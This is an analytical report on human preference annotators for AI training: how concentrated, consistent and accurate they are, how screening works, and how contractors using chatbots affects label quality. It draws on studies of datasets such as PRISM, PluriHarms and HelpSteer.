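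The project encouraged heavy use by giving volunteers points for each task and ranking them on daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points depended on how other users received a contribution, so a volunteer who wrote spam could lose points. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most reports and negative labels. Kilcher and colleagues still suspected that some people might have used automated tools to enter data.

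The project produced its published rankings by using a voting method to combine several volunteers' rankings of the same answers. Other volunteers could therefore outvote one careless but prolific volunteer on any given prompt, which is not possible in a dataset with one label per comparison. However, the reported concentration covers all kinds of contribution, and the people who wrote the most messages may not be the ones who ranked the most answers.

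PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, took the opposite approach. Its researchers recruited all 1,500 participants, some of them in samples meant to represent the UK and US populations. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), each rating is linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile of the participant. Anyone can therefore count the ratings per person, recompute a result without one person's ratings, or test whether each person's ratings are consistent with one another.

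### When a few people write the examples

A dataset can look better than it is when a few annotators produce most of it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets for testing language understanding, all with examples written by crowdworkers. For MNLI, workers wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. The other two contain multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA about science and CommonsenseQA about everyday knowledge.

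| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share written by the top five | Accuracy without writer ID | Accuracy with writer ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

The last two columns come from their first experiment. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each dataset twice, once unchanged and once with an identifier for the writer added to every example. Who wrote an example should not affect which answer is right, yet adding the identifier improved accuracy on all three datasets. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two gains were statistically significant. Presumably some writers had habits that gave away the answer, such as phrasing correct and incorrect options differently.

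The second experiment tested whether BERT could recognise the five most prolific writers from the text alone. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often its guesses are right, and has a maximum of 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the top writers of CommonsenseQA. BERT recognised the most prolific writer of OpenBookQA, who produced 24 percent of the dataset, with a score of 0.8. In MNLI, where the work was less concentrated, scores were below 0.5.

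In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues trained the model without certain writers' examples and then tested it on those examples. They compared the result with a random split of the same size, in which the same people could appear in both the training and test data. For OpenBookQA, they did this with five groups of five less prolific writers. For every group, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random split. Results for the other two datasets were mixed, with losses of up to about 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, but also some gains.

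To test whether a writer's examples were simply harder than average, the researchers held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10 to 30 percent of that writer's examples into the training data, removing others to keep the total constant. If the examples were simply harder, seeing a few of them should have made little difference. But accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five top writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, while it barely changed for MNLI. In the two smaller and more concentrated datasets, the model had evidently been learning individual writers' habits as well as the task.

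A developer who tests a model on examples by the same few people who wrote its training data will overestimate how well it handles other people's examples. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test data.

These experiments resemble a test of how much a model depends on particular writers, except that the test examples change too. They measure how well the model performs on examples by a writer left out of training, not whether it gets worse on a fixed test. They show a drawback of relying on a few writers, but they don't show that the prolific writers supplied better examples.

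Preference annotators mostly choose between answers that a model wrote, so they have fewer chances to leave such traces. InstructGPT's loss of less than three points on labelers absent from training is much smaller than the losses on OpenBookQA, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. But annotators often write the prompts too, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, and their choice of subjects and phrasing then determines which comparisons the dataset contains.

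Prolific contributors to one dataset can also influence others. BeaverTails drew many of its prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, so the 50 or so prolific red-teamers probably wrote a large share of those prompts, even though a different team judged the answers. A count of labels per annotator in BeaverTails would not show this.

### What developers disclosed later

None of these figures describes a current commercial model. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey covers models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever publicly described in detail how they collected human feedback, and all three disclosed much less about later models.

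Chalkidis found nothing further on how OpenAI hired, selected or trained annotators for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic stated that it works with outside platforms that engage and manage the workers for Claude 3 and Claude 4, and listed the kinds of task they do. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them. Claude is the only one of the six families with a public preference dataset, which dates from 2022. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much of the data behind any recent model from these companies came from a few annotators.

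Developers increasingly train on data that AI models generate, and Chalkidis notes that it is often unclear from the most recent documents whether the developer used human preference data at all. We therefore can't assume that 20 people still supply 80 percent of Anthropic's preference data.

The most recent information about the workforce comes from journalists. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI projects. One document indicates that these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. A small share of them could still do much of the labelling, as happened among the OpenAssistant volunteers.

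Two of the three contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One of the three admitted using AI for it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Another said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". All three are anonymous, and they gave impressions rather than a count. However, Mercor, which employed two of them, confirmed that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

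AI use would also make agreement rates harder to interpret. Two contractors who paste the same comparison into the same chatbot will usually give the same label, so their high agreement would make them look reliable. But both labels would reflect the chatbot's errors, so a developer who paid both contractors would learn little more than from asking the chatbot once.

Some contractors review others' work. The instructions that Cox obtained tell them to look at the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell the people they review why they suspect AI. They may not use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable. Typical signs of AI use include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. If these reviewers catch most of the bad work, the quality of the data may depend heavily on them, even though they supply few of the original labels. The article gives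 no figures for how much they catch or how often they wrongly accuse someone.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. In the theory's terms, this person is a spammer in the first case and has an accuracy close to zero in the second. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. The effect of one such person is indeed small. If 300 people label equally many comparisons and are normally right 75 percent of the time, one person who always picks the worse answer lowers the share of correct labels by only 0.25 percentage points. Thirty such people would lower it by 7.5 points.

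### From counts to accuracy

To find out whether prolific annotators are also accurate, researchers need each person's labels, which many public datasets omit. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 originally contained only the average of several annotators' scores for each answer, though *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that a later update added the individual scores.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used labels of this kind to estimate a reliability score for each annotator. In HelpSteer2, the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. In MultiPref, another public preference dataset, most were between 0.5 and 0.8, with a tail below 0.4. Most of the people in that tail had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate. Comparing prolific annotators with occasional ones can therefore mislead, because the worst scores will tend to belong to occasional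 annotators even if the two groups are equally careful.

Annotators may not divide into a careful few and a careless majority. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for such a division in how consistent people were with themselves and found a continuous range.

Even reliable estimates of annotators' accuracy would not show whether the quality of the data depended on a few of them. Anthropic's 20 prolific workers could have been excellent judges, yet other workers might have done just as well. Testing this would have required retraining the reward model without their labels, on only about a fifth of the data.

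## Tests of whether annotators are consistent with themselves

Researchers can test an annotator's self-consistency, a proxy for accuracy, by showing them the same item twice. A spammer who picks between two answers at random will contradict themselves half the time, while a careful annotator should mostly repeat their choice. The test doesn't show who supplies most of the labels or whether a model depends on them.

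The formula for agreement between two annotators also applies to one person judging the same item twice. Someone with accuracy p gives the same label both times with probability [1 + (2p − 1)²] / 2. This is 52 percent for p = 0.60, 62.5 percent for p = 0.75 and 90.5 percent for p = 0.95. A repeat test could therefore be used to estimate (2p − 1)² without an answer key, and this quantity is approximately the information in each person's labels.

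However, the formula assumes that the second judgment is independent of the first. An annotator who remembers their earlier choices will look perfectly consistent, and so will one with a fixed bias. High self-consistency is therefore weaker evidence that an annotator is careful than low self-consistency is that their labels are unreliable.

### Repeated judgments in two datasets

The main evidence comes from the researchers who found a continuous range of consistency among annotators instead of two separate groups. They reanalysed PRISM, in which people rated answers from 1 to 100, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset of harm ratings. *PluriHarms* asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful AI answer would be. Everyone rated every prompt once, so the ratings are not concentrated among a few annotators.

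Neither dataset repeats items systematically, so the researchers searched for near-repeats. They used software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, up to a maximum of 1. They counted two items as matching if they scored at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains some exact repeats, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, which contains none. They called a matching pair inconsistent if the same person's ratings of the two items differed by at least 15 points.

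| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs that were inconsistent | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The researchers conclude that inconsistency is typical of annotators, rather than limited to a few careless ones. If so, screening out those few would leave most of the inconsistency in the data.

The choice of threshold accounts for part of this result. The researchers chose 15 points partly because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired ratings. If those differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32 percent would exceed one standard deviation, whatever its size. The PluriHarms rate is close to that, so it is better evidence that people's ratings often move by 15 points than that a third of their judgments are defective.

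### Why PRISM's two rates differ

In PRISM, the median annotator's inconsistency rate is almost three times the pooled rate across all pairs. If both figures cover the same people, the less consistent half of annotators supplied at most about 35 percent of the pairs, because a larger share would produce more inconsistent pairs than the pooled rate allows. In that case, annotators with many pairs must have been more consistent on average.

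This could happen if nine people each had one inconsistent pair out of two, and a tenth person had six out of 60. The median rate would be 50 percent, but the pooled rate would be only 19 percent. Such imbalances arise easily because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of repeats. Rating the same reply twice produces one pair, while rating it ten times produces 45.

This doesn't mean that prolific annotators are more careful. A person with many pairs may have repeatedly received the same stock reply and found it easy to score. The gap between the two rates could also arise if the median leaves out people with no inconsistent pairs. Comparing each person's rate with their number of pairs, separately for easy and difficult items, would distinguish these explanations.

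*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports a result more favourable to annotators. In 44 cases, a participant rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, usually because two related models had produced identical text. The median difference between these ratings was one point and the mean was 5.8, and three-quarters of the differences were at most 6.25 points. When different people rated the same answer to the same prompt, their scores spanned 35 points on average. Participants therefore agreed with themselves much more than with one another, but most of the repeats appeared within a single turn, where it is easy to give matching scores.

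### Greetings, duplicates and unstable opinions

The consistency study also examined 44 PRISM cases, but a different set. It kept only pairs with the same prompt, answer and model whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. The researchers read each case and sorted it by its likely cause:

- In 25 cases, they thought the annotator had no real opinion. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
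- In 14 cases, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other.
- In four cases, the annotator seemed confused or inattentive. One gave scores of 91 and 50 to an answer that merely repeated the user's words.
- In one case, the annotator seemed to hold a real but unsettled view.

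These proportions describe only large inconsistencies, not ratings in general. The sorting also relied on the type of content, so all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges predictably ended up in the first group. An annotator who scores greetings inconsistently may still read carefully when an answer contains something to judge.

The researchers treat these cases as ratings made on different occasions, but PRISM's design suggests that many were not. From the second turn of a conversation, participants rated two answers sampled from the same model side by side, and the two were sometimes identical. In one published case, the user's message was "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", and the model's reply mentioned investing. The annotator scored this same reply both 100 and 50. The annotator is unlikely to have typed that message in two separate conversations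 and received the same reply each time.

A participant who sees the same answer twice on one screen might score one copy and ignore the other. Four of the nine PRISM cases that the researchers describe include a score of exactly 50, which could mean the participant left the slider in the middle. That would suggest haste or a confusing interface rather than an opinion that changed over time.

### When the prompts are not the same

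Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so that analysis depends on whether the matched prompts deserve the same rating. The researchers examined seven pairs, judged three to be equivalent, and decided which prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. They then counted ratings of equivalent prompts as inconsistent only if they differed by more than 30 points. For the other pairs, they counted ratings as inconsistent if the less harmful prompt was rated more than 15 points higher.

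| Subject of the two prompts | Expected ratings | Mean ratings | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equal | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | Equal | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | Equal | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Gaining children's trust online | First higher | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3.0% |
| Student records | Second higher | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7.4% |
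| Cruelty to a cat | Second higher | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Objects used for self-injury | Second higher | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11.2% |

By these stricter definitions, 11.6 percent of the 673 paired ratings were inconsistent, about a third of the headline rate. The simple 15-point rule also counts annotators as inconsistent when they correctly notice a difference between two prompts. In these seven pairs, about 219 paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and in almost half of those (about 106) the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

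Even the "equivalent" pairs are debatable. One of the app prompts specifies "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. The first reactor prompt scored 15 points higher on average, so many people evidently found its wording more dangerous. Still, some individual differences are hard to defend, such as one annotator's scores of 100 and 0 for the two reactor prompts.

The clearest pattern is that inconsistency depends on the item. People rarely contradicted themselves about Goldman Sachs, but the same people did so over four times as often about the app. A developer who tested them only on the Goldman Sachs question would find almost everyone reliable.

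Seven pairs are too few to rank individual annotators. If every annotator had the same 35.7 percent chance of being inconsistent on each pair, about 5 percent of them would have no inconsistencies and about 6 percent would have five or more. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person.

### A measure that can mistake strictness for consistency

To compare annotators on more of the data, the researchers used a measure that needs no repeats. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts by theme, and the researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts:

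ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of that person's ratings chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings within a theme are no more alike than their ratings in general. Most annotators averaged below 1, and the distribution had no separate peaks for careful and careless people.

The researchers tested age, gender, education, income, politics, social media use and several psychological measures, among other traits, and none had a clear effect on the ratio. The variance between themes was more than four times the variance between annotators, whose underlying averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.09.

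This is the strongest part of the case against the claim that a few careful annotators carry the quality of preference data, but screening may have already removed the careless annotators. Li and colleagues recruited 108 people for the main task, and PluriHarms includes 100 of them. It excludes those who failed attention checks, a common form of screening.

More seriously, the ratio does not measure whether people repeat their judgments. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150 prompts across that range. A careful annotator should therefore give different ratings to prompts on the same theme.

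Suppose two annotators rate ten prompts, five harmless and five about weapons, and the weapons prompts vary in danger. The strict annotator gives every harmless prompt 0 and every weapons prompt 100. Their ratio for weapons is 0, which looks perfectly consistent. The lenient annotator gives 100 to the two most dangerous weapons prompts and 0 to everything else, so their ratio is about 1.7 and they look worse than random. Yet both follow a fixed rule and would repeat every rating exactly. The strict annotator may even have reacted to a word like "gun" without reading the rest of the prompt.

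The simpler 15-point rule also depends on how people use the scale. Someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent under it, even if they don't read the prompts. The ratio corrects for a narrow range because it compares each person's ratings with their other ratings, so halving all of someone's scores wouldn't change it. But it doesn't correct for where a person draws the line between harmless and harmful.

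This weakens one of the study's most striking findings. Annotators with a ratio below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers infer that unstable annotators are more permissive. But the strict and lenient annotators in the example would produce the same pattern even if their ratings were stable. Measuring how much of the difference reflects care would require real repeats.

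### What filtering changed

The researchers also tested whether removing inconsistent annotators would change the labels. According to the appendix, their cut-off was the median ratio, so the filter discards half the annotators. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and labelled it harmful or harmless by majority, with 50 points as the dividing line. They did this with all annotators, then with only those below the median, and then with only those above it.

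The study reports that filtering flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but its appendix gives a different picture. Using only the more consistent half changed 17 labels, which is 11.3 percent of the 150 prompts. Using only the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. (It could also be 17 out of a smaller set of about 91 prompts.)

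Filtering shifts mean ratings by 6.6 points, not by over 13 points, as it does according to the abstract. The two halves differ by 13.2 points, and discarding one of two equal halves moves the overall mean by half that difference.

This simulation comes closest to testing whether the data's quality depends on a few careful annotators, but it doesn't include a comparison that discards a random half of the annotators. The flips also don't show which labels were right. A stricter panel will call more prompts harmful whether or not it is more careful, and filtering may remove legitimate dissent along with noise. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

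### A lasting trait or a passing state

Giving each annotator a fixed reliability weight makes sense only if how careful they are stays fairly stable. If the same person is careful in the morning and careless at night, a developer should assess work sessions instead of people.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that an annotator's state, including mood and attention, could change their preferences. They suggest that people under sustained strain may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of labels came from strained annotators who were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, a comforting answer that would otherwise win half its comparisons would win 53 percent. Collecting more labels from the same mix of annotators would not remove this bias.

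Shared working conditions could also make many annotators' judgments partly redundant. If 1,000 annotators worked in groups of 200, and judgments within each group had a correlation of 0.1, their labels would carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. Repeating questions within one session might not reveal the effect of these conditions, since a strained annotator could make the same distorted choice twice.

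These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a proposal without data from preference annotators, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation, where workers repeatedly see disturbing material. Their planned pilot would compare the answers of three versions of an AI model. GPT-4o, not people, judged the new comparisons used in the pilot's preference training. Testing the main claim would require annotators' ratings over time and records of what they had seen. Finding no drift in their preferences within sessions would count against the claim.

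*Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) examined individual workers' habits on a different task, in which 73 crowdworkers wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages. The researchers recorded signs of low-effort shortcuts, such as spending little time, copying from the passage, reusing the same phrasing and always listing the correct answer first. They also gave 49 of the workers puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Workers who gave the obvious answer more often also tended to take more shortcuts, though the correlations were moderate. This suggests that shortcuts partly reflect a lasting way of thinking, although nobody retested the workers months later.

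The researchers found no sign of fatigue. Shortcuts had almost no correlation with how many questions a worker had already written, and only weak correlations with the length or difficulty of the passage. But the researchers had asked workers to write no more than 32 questions each, too few to show the effects of weeks of labelling.

Shortcuts were common, but some people took far more than others. For each of six measures of shortcut-taking, Malaviya and colleagues identified the quarter of workers who took shortcuts most. In total, 68 percent of workers were in the top quarter for at least one measure, and 14 percent for at least four. If the six measures were unrelated, the figures would be about 82 and 4 percent. Low effort was therefore somewhat concentrated in the same people, although some of the overlap may exist because related measures, such as time spent and length of text, capture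 the same behaviour.

These differences also affected the trained models. A model trained on questions from the third of workers who used the most shortcuts, by a combined measure, answered 83.4 percent of the remaining questions correctly. Models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers averaged 86.9 percent. The test questions differed between the two conditions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. The effect could be smaller for preference data, where annotators write less.

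## Experiments in recruiting and screening annotators

If careless work is partly a lasting habit, a developer can test applicants and hire only those who do well. Screening experiments measure how many applicants meet a standard and whether those who pass give better labels afterwards. They provide evidence mostly about accuracy, with agreement as the usual proxy, and little about concentration or dependence.

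### From 200 workers to 12

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) searched Amazon Mechanical Turk for people who could judge machine-written summaries. Like preference labelling, this task requires close reading. They accepted only US workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent.

The qualification test paid $1 and began with training in six criteria, such as whether a summary is grammatical and whether everything in it appears in the article. Workers restated the instructions in their own words, then judged three summaries, answering yes or no on each criterion. The last summary came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

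| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Took the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake in their verdicts | 26 |
| Began the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |

Excluding the 62 people who failed the attention check raised the average Krippendorff's alpha on the test from 0.25 to 0.41. Another 112 workers passed the check by following the highlighted instruction, but were eliminated for making more than one mistake in their verdicts.

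Someone who gives the expected verdict 90 percent of the time has only about a 45 percent chance of meeting the standard of at most one mistake in 18. Many competent people probably failed, so the final 6 percent is not an estimate of the share of experienced workers who are careful.

In the endurance task, workers read ten articles and rated four summaries of each from 1 to 10 on how well they captured the most important information. This took about an hour and paid $7.50. The researchers wanted people who could handle a large workload, and found they needed ratings for at least eight articles to distinguish a worker's agreement with others from chance.

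However, a worker only had to finish the task to pass. Seven of the 26 workers never started, seven gave up partway, and nobody failed for giving poor ratings. The task therefore selected for availability as well as stamina, since a careful worker with better-paid work elsewhere had good reason to leave.

The screening also let through a careless worker, one of the 12, who submitted most of their ratings in less time than it takes to read the article at 130 words a minute. Removing this worker raised alpha on the endurance task from 0.396 to 0.454.

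The search cost $514, or about $43 per qualified worker.

### Agreement on a new task

Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 a different task, which was to compare 30 reference summaries with four candidates each and score from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in the other. Eight of the 12 finished within a week. For comparison, the researchers recruited eight people through CloudResearch, a platform for finding high-quality annotators, and 276 Mechanical Turk workers who had not taken the tests.

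| Group | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Selected workers who finished | 0.534 |
| CloudResearch workers | 0.513 |
| Unscreened workers | 0.080 |
| Unscreened workers, median of each group of five | 0.188 |

The unscreened workers had met the same requirements for experience and approval rate, so a good record on the platform was little guarantee of quality. Combining annotations from five of them helped only slightly. Keeping only those who had spent long enough to read the text and had completed at least three of the 30 sets made almost no difference.

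A statistical filter called MACE, which estimates each worker's reliability from the labels, raised alpha to 0.380 while keeping 19 percent of the unscreened workers. A stricter setting raised alpha to 0.754 but left 12 of the 30 sets without any ratings. The researchers calculated that filtering with MACE after the work was done cost $175 per usable worker on this task, compared with $27 for the selected workers and $31 for CloudResearch.

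Selection may not explain the whole gap between 0.534 and 0.080. The selected workers had received training on a related task, and each scored all 30 sets, while the average unscreened worker scored two. Someone who scores 120 candidates has time to learn to use the scale consistently. To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers would have had to give randomly chosen workers the same training and workload.

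### Agreement without correctness

The researchers also compared the workers with experts on 50 randomly chosen scores. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the selected workers it was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The result for the CloudResearch workers was similar, at 0.08.

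The interval is so wide that the selected workers could have judged much like the experts or quite differently. They may have been good judges, but their high agreement with one another doesn't establish that. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, so the experts' standard was not too idiosyncratic for others to match.

The published correlation of 0.03 may be too low. The paper lists the 50 scores, which give a correlation of about 0.33, with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.56. The published interval is as wide as about ten scores would produce. Even 0.33 is modest for a group whose members agreed so well.

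One of the 50 items shows that a whole group of annotators can make the same mistake. The reference summary said that chief executives who avoid the press are rare, and the candidate said only that Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight. When asked whether the candidate's information appeared in the reference, the selected workers and the CloudResearch workers each gave a median score of 5, the maximum, while the experts' median was 1.

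Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. When three researchers did the endurance task, their alpha was 0.201, about half that of the 12 selected workers.

### What each screening tool detects

| Tool | What it detects | How to pass without care |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Wrong answers to items with a known answer | Recognise the test items, or get the answers from other workers |
| Attention checks | Failure to read an instruction | Skim for text that looks out of place |
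| Reading time | Answers that come faster than anyone can read | Leave the page open before answering |
| Repeated items | Contradictory choices | Remember the first choice, or follow a fixed rule such as "pick the longer answer" |
| Writing samples | Poor command of the language or a misunderstood task | Submit someone else's text or a chatbot's, or write well and then judge carelessly |

Anthropic selected crowdworkers by the quality of their conversations, which assessed their writing but did not show whether good writers also judged well. Gold questions test judgment more directly.

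*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested gold questions on preference data. Ninety annotators each judged nine comparisons, two of them gold questions, and earned a bonus for getting both right. Those who got both right were also more accurate on the other seven. Half the annotators received realistic gold questions and half received "instructed" ones, which are closer to attention checks. The realistic questions better separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones.

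Two gold questions are still a coarse filter. A spammer passes both 25 percent of the time, an annotator with 0.75 accuracy 56 percent of the time, and one with 0.95 accuracy 90 percent of the time. In a pool with ten annotators at 0.95 and 90 at 0.75, about 85 percent of those who passed would be from the less accurate group.

Asking annotators more test questions catches more careless people but also excludes more careful ones. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), an image-labelling project, admitted only workers who scored at least 85 percent on an exam, then made about one task in ten a hidden gold question and blocked workers for wrong answers. If a single mistake were enough, someone who is right 95 percent of the time would have only a 36 percent chance of completing the daily limit of 200 tasks without being blocked. The researchers set that limit to keep a variety of people in the dataset.

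Attention checks can be too lenient. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) placed three checks among every 30 posts and excluded the labels of participants who failed two. A participant who reads only half the posts, and fails every check they skip, has an even chance of having their labels kept.

Repeated items have an advantage over expert checks on close calls, because even careful annotators often disagree with an expert on these but should usually repeat their own choices. In Liu and colleagues' model, repeats measured an annotator's care more precisely than expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes, even when careful people sometimes changed their minds.

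### Removing people, labels and disputed items

The HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker Nvidia show how quality control affects annotator agreement and reward models. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators took a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample responses. The vendor, Scale AI, then had people review every annotation at least twice. But only one person annotated each response, so agreement between annotators couldn't be measured.

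Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, hired about 1,000 annotators and collected at least three ratings for each response, plus two more when the first three differed widely. They clarified the guidelines and kept only the three ratings that agreed most. The vendor removed the work of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Together these steps raised the weighted kappa for helpfulness, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, from 0.465 to 0.706.

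The researchers then dropped about 10 percent of the samples because their remaining ratings were still more than two points apart. This brought kappa to 0.791. By the end, they and the vendor had excluded about half of all annotations. Because so many changes happened together, the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from removing annotators.

Wang and colleagues also trained the language model Llama 3 70B separately on four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the better answer should get the higher score. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8, compared with 79.1 for OpenAssistant, 73.9 for Anthropic's data and 66.1 for the first HelpSteer. Screening cannot fully explain these differences, since the first HelpSteer had an entrance test and human reviews but scored lowest. The datasets also differ in their prompts,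 answers and rating scales.

Keeping only the labels that agree most raises agreement automatically. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three of them must make the same choice. A developer who keeps three matching labels for each comparison will report perfect agreement, even though no one read the answers.

Dropping disputed comparisons has a similar effect. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per item. Keeping all the annotators but removing the 10 to 12 percent of items with the largest disagreements raised the weighted kappa for preferences from 0.43 to 0.72.

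The same students also rated each answer separately, and the items they disagreed on were mostly different between the two formats. This suggests that not all of those items were inherently ambiguous. Some of the disagreement probably came from how the question was asked or from momentary lapses.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such cleaning improves a reward model, using a later set of labels on the HelpSteer2 answers. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers again kept the three closest labels, and they dropped the comparison if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three labels were −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the comparison was dropped.

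These two steps raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and leaving out ties raised it to 0.878. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports only 0.389 for the individual annotators' preferences in HelpSteer2, and 0.268 for MultiPref. The high published figures therefore measure agreement in the cleaned data, not the annotators' original agreement.

The reward model improved much less than kappa did:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
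|---|---|
| Three closest labels, disputed comparisons removed | 93.7 |
| Three closest labels, disputed comparisons kept | 92.7 |
| All labels, disputed comparisons kept | 92.3 |

Discarding outlying labels gained 0.4 points, and dropping disputed comparisons gained another 1.0. The smaller gain amounts to about a dozen of the 2,985 tasks, so it could easily be luck. Cleaning seems to help a little, but this experiment doesn't test whether quality depends on particular annotators, because the outlying label may come from a different annotator each time.

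*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor, used a much larger and more specialised workforce of over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. The published comparisons average between 19 and 32 judgments per annotator, although some people may have done far more.

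After the same kind of filtering, kappa was 0.890 overall. It was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code, and 0.896 for general questions, which had no special entry requirement. The higher requirements therefore had no visible effect on agreement, though they may still have improved accuracy.

The researchers compared reward models built from the same starting model on two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The best scores with the new data were 82.4 and 73.7, compared with 77.3 and 68.6 for HelpSteer2-Preference. But the new dataset was over four times as large and covered more kinds of task, and no experiment isolated the effect of selecting annotators.

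Even qualified, careful annotators can produce labels that do worse on a particular test because of the instructions they were given. A reward model trained only on the code annotators' labels scored 54.8 on JudgeBench's coding tasks, below the 59.5 of a model trained only on general questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmark rewards only correct code, while they had told annotators to consider comments and coding style too.

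### Workers who use AI

Chatbots make most of these screening tools easier to pass. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of quality checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to catch machines. A correct answer to an attention check is therefore evidence that the item was read, but not that a person read it.

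It is less clear how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger to surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found chatbots were not yet doing so. Both research teams include employees of Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Neither team studied preference labelling, where workers can stay on a project for weeks and have more to gain from a shortcut.

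People can also cheat without AI. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Approval records and qualifications belong to the account, so the person who passes a test may not be the one who later does the work.

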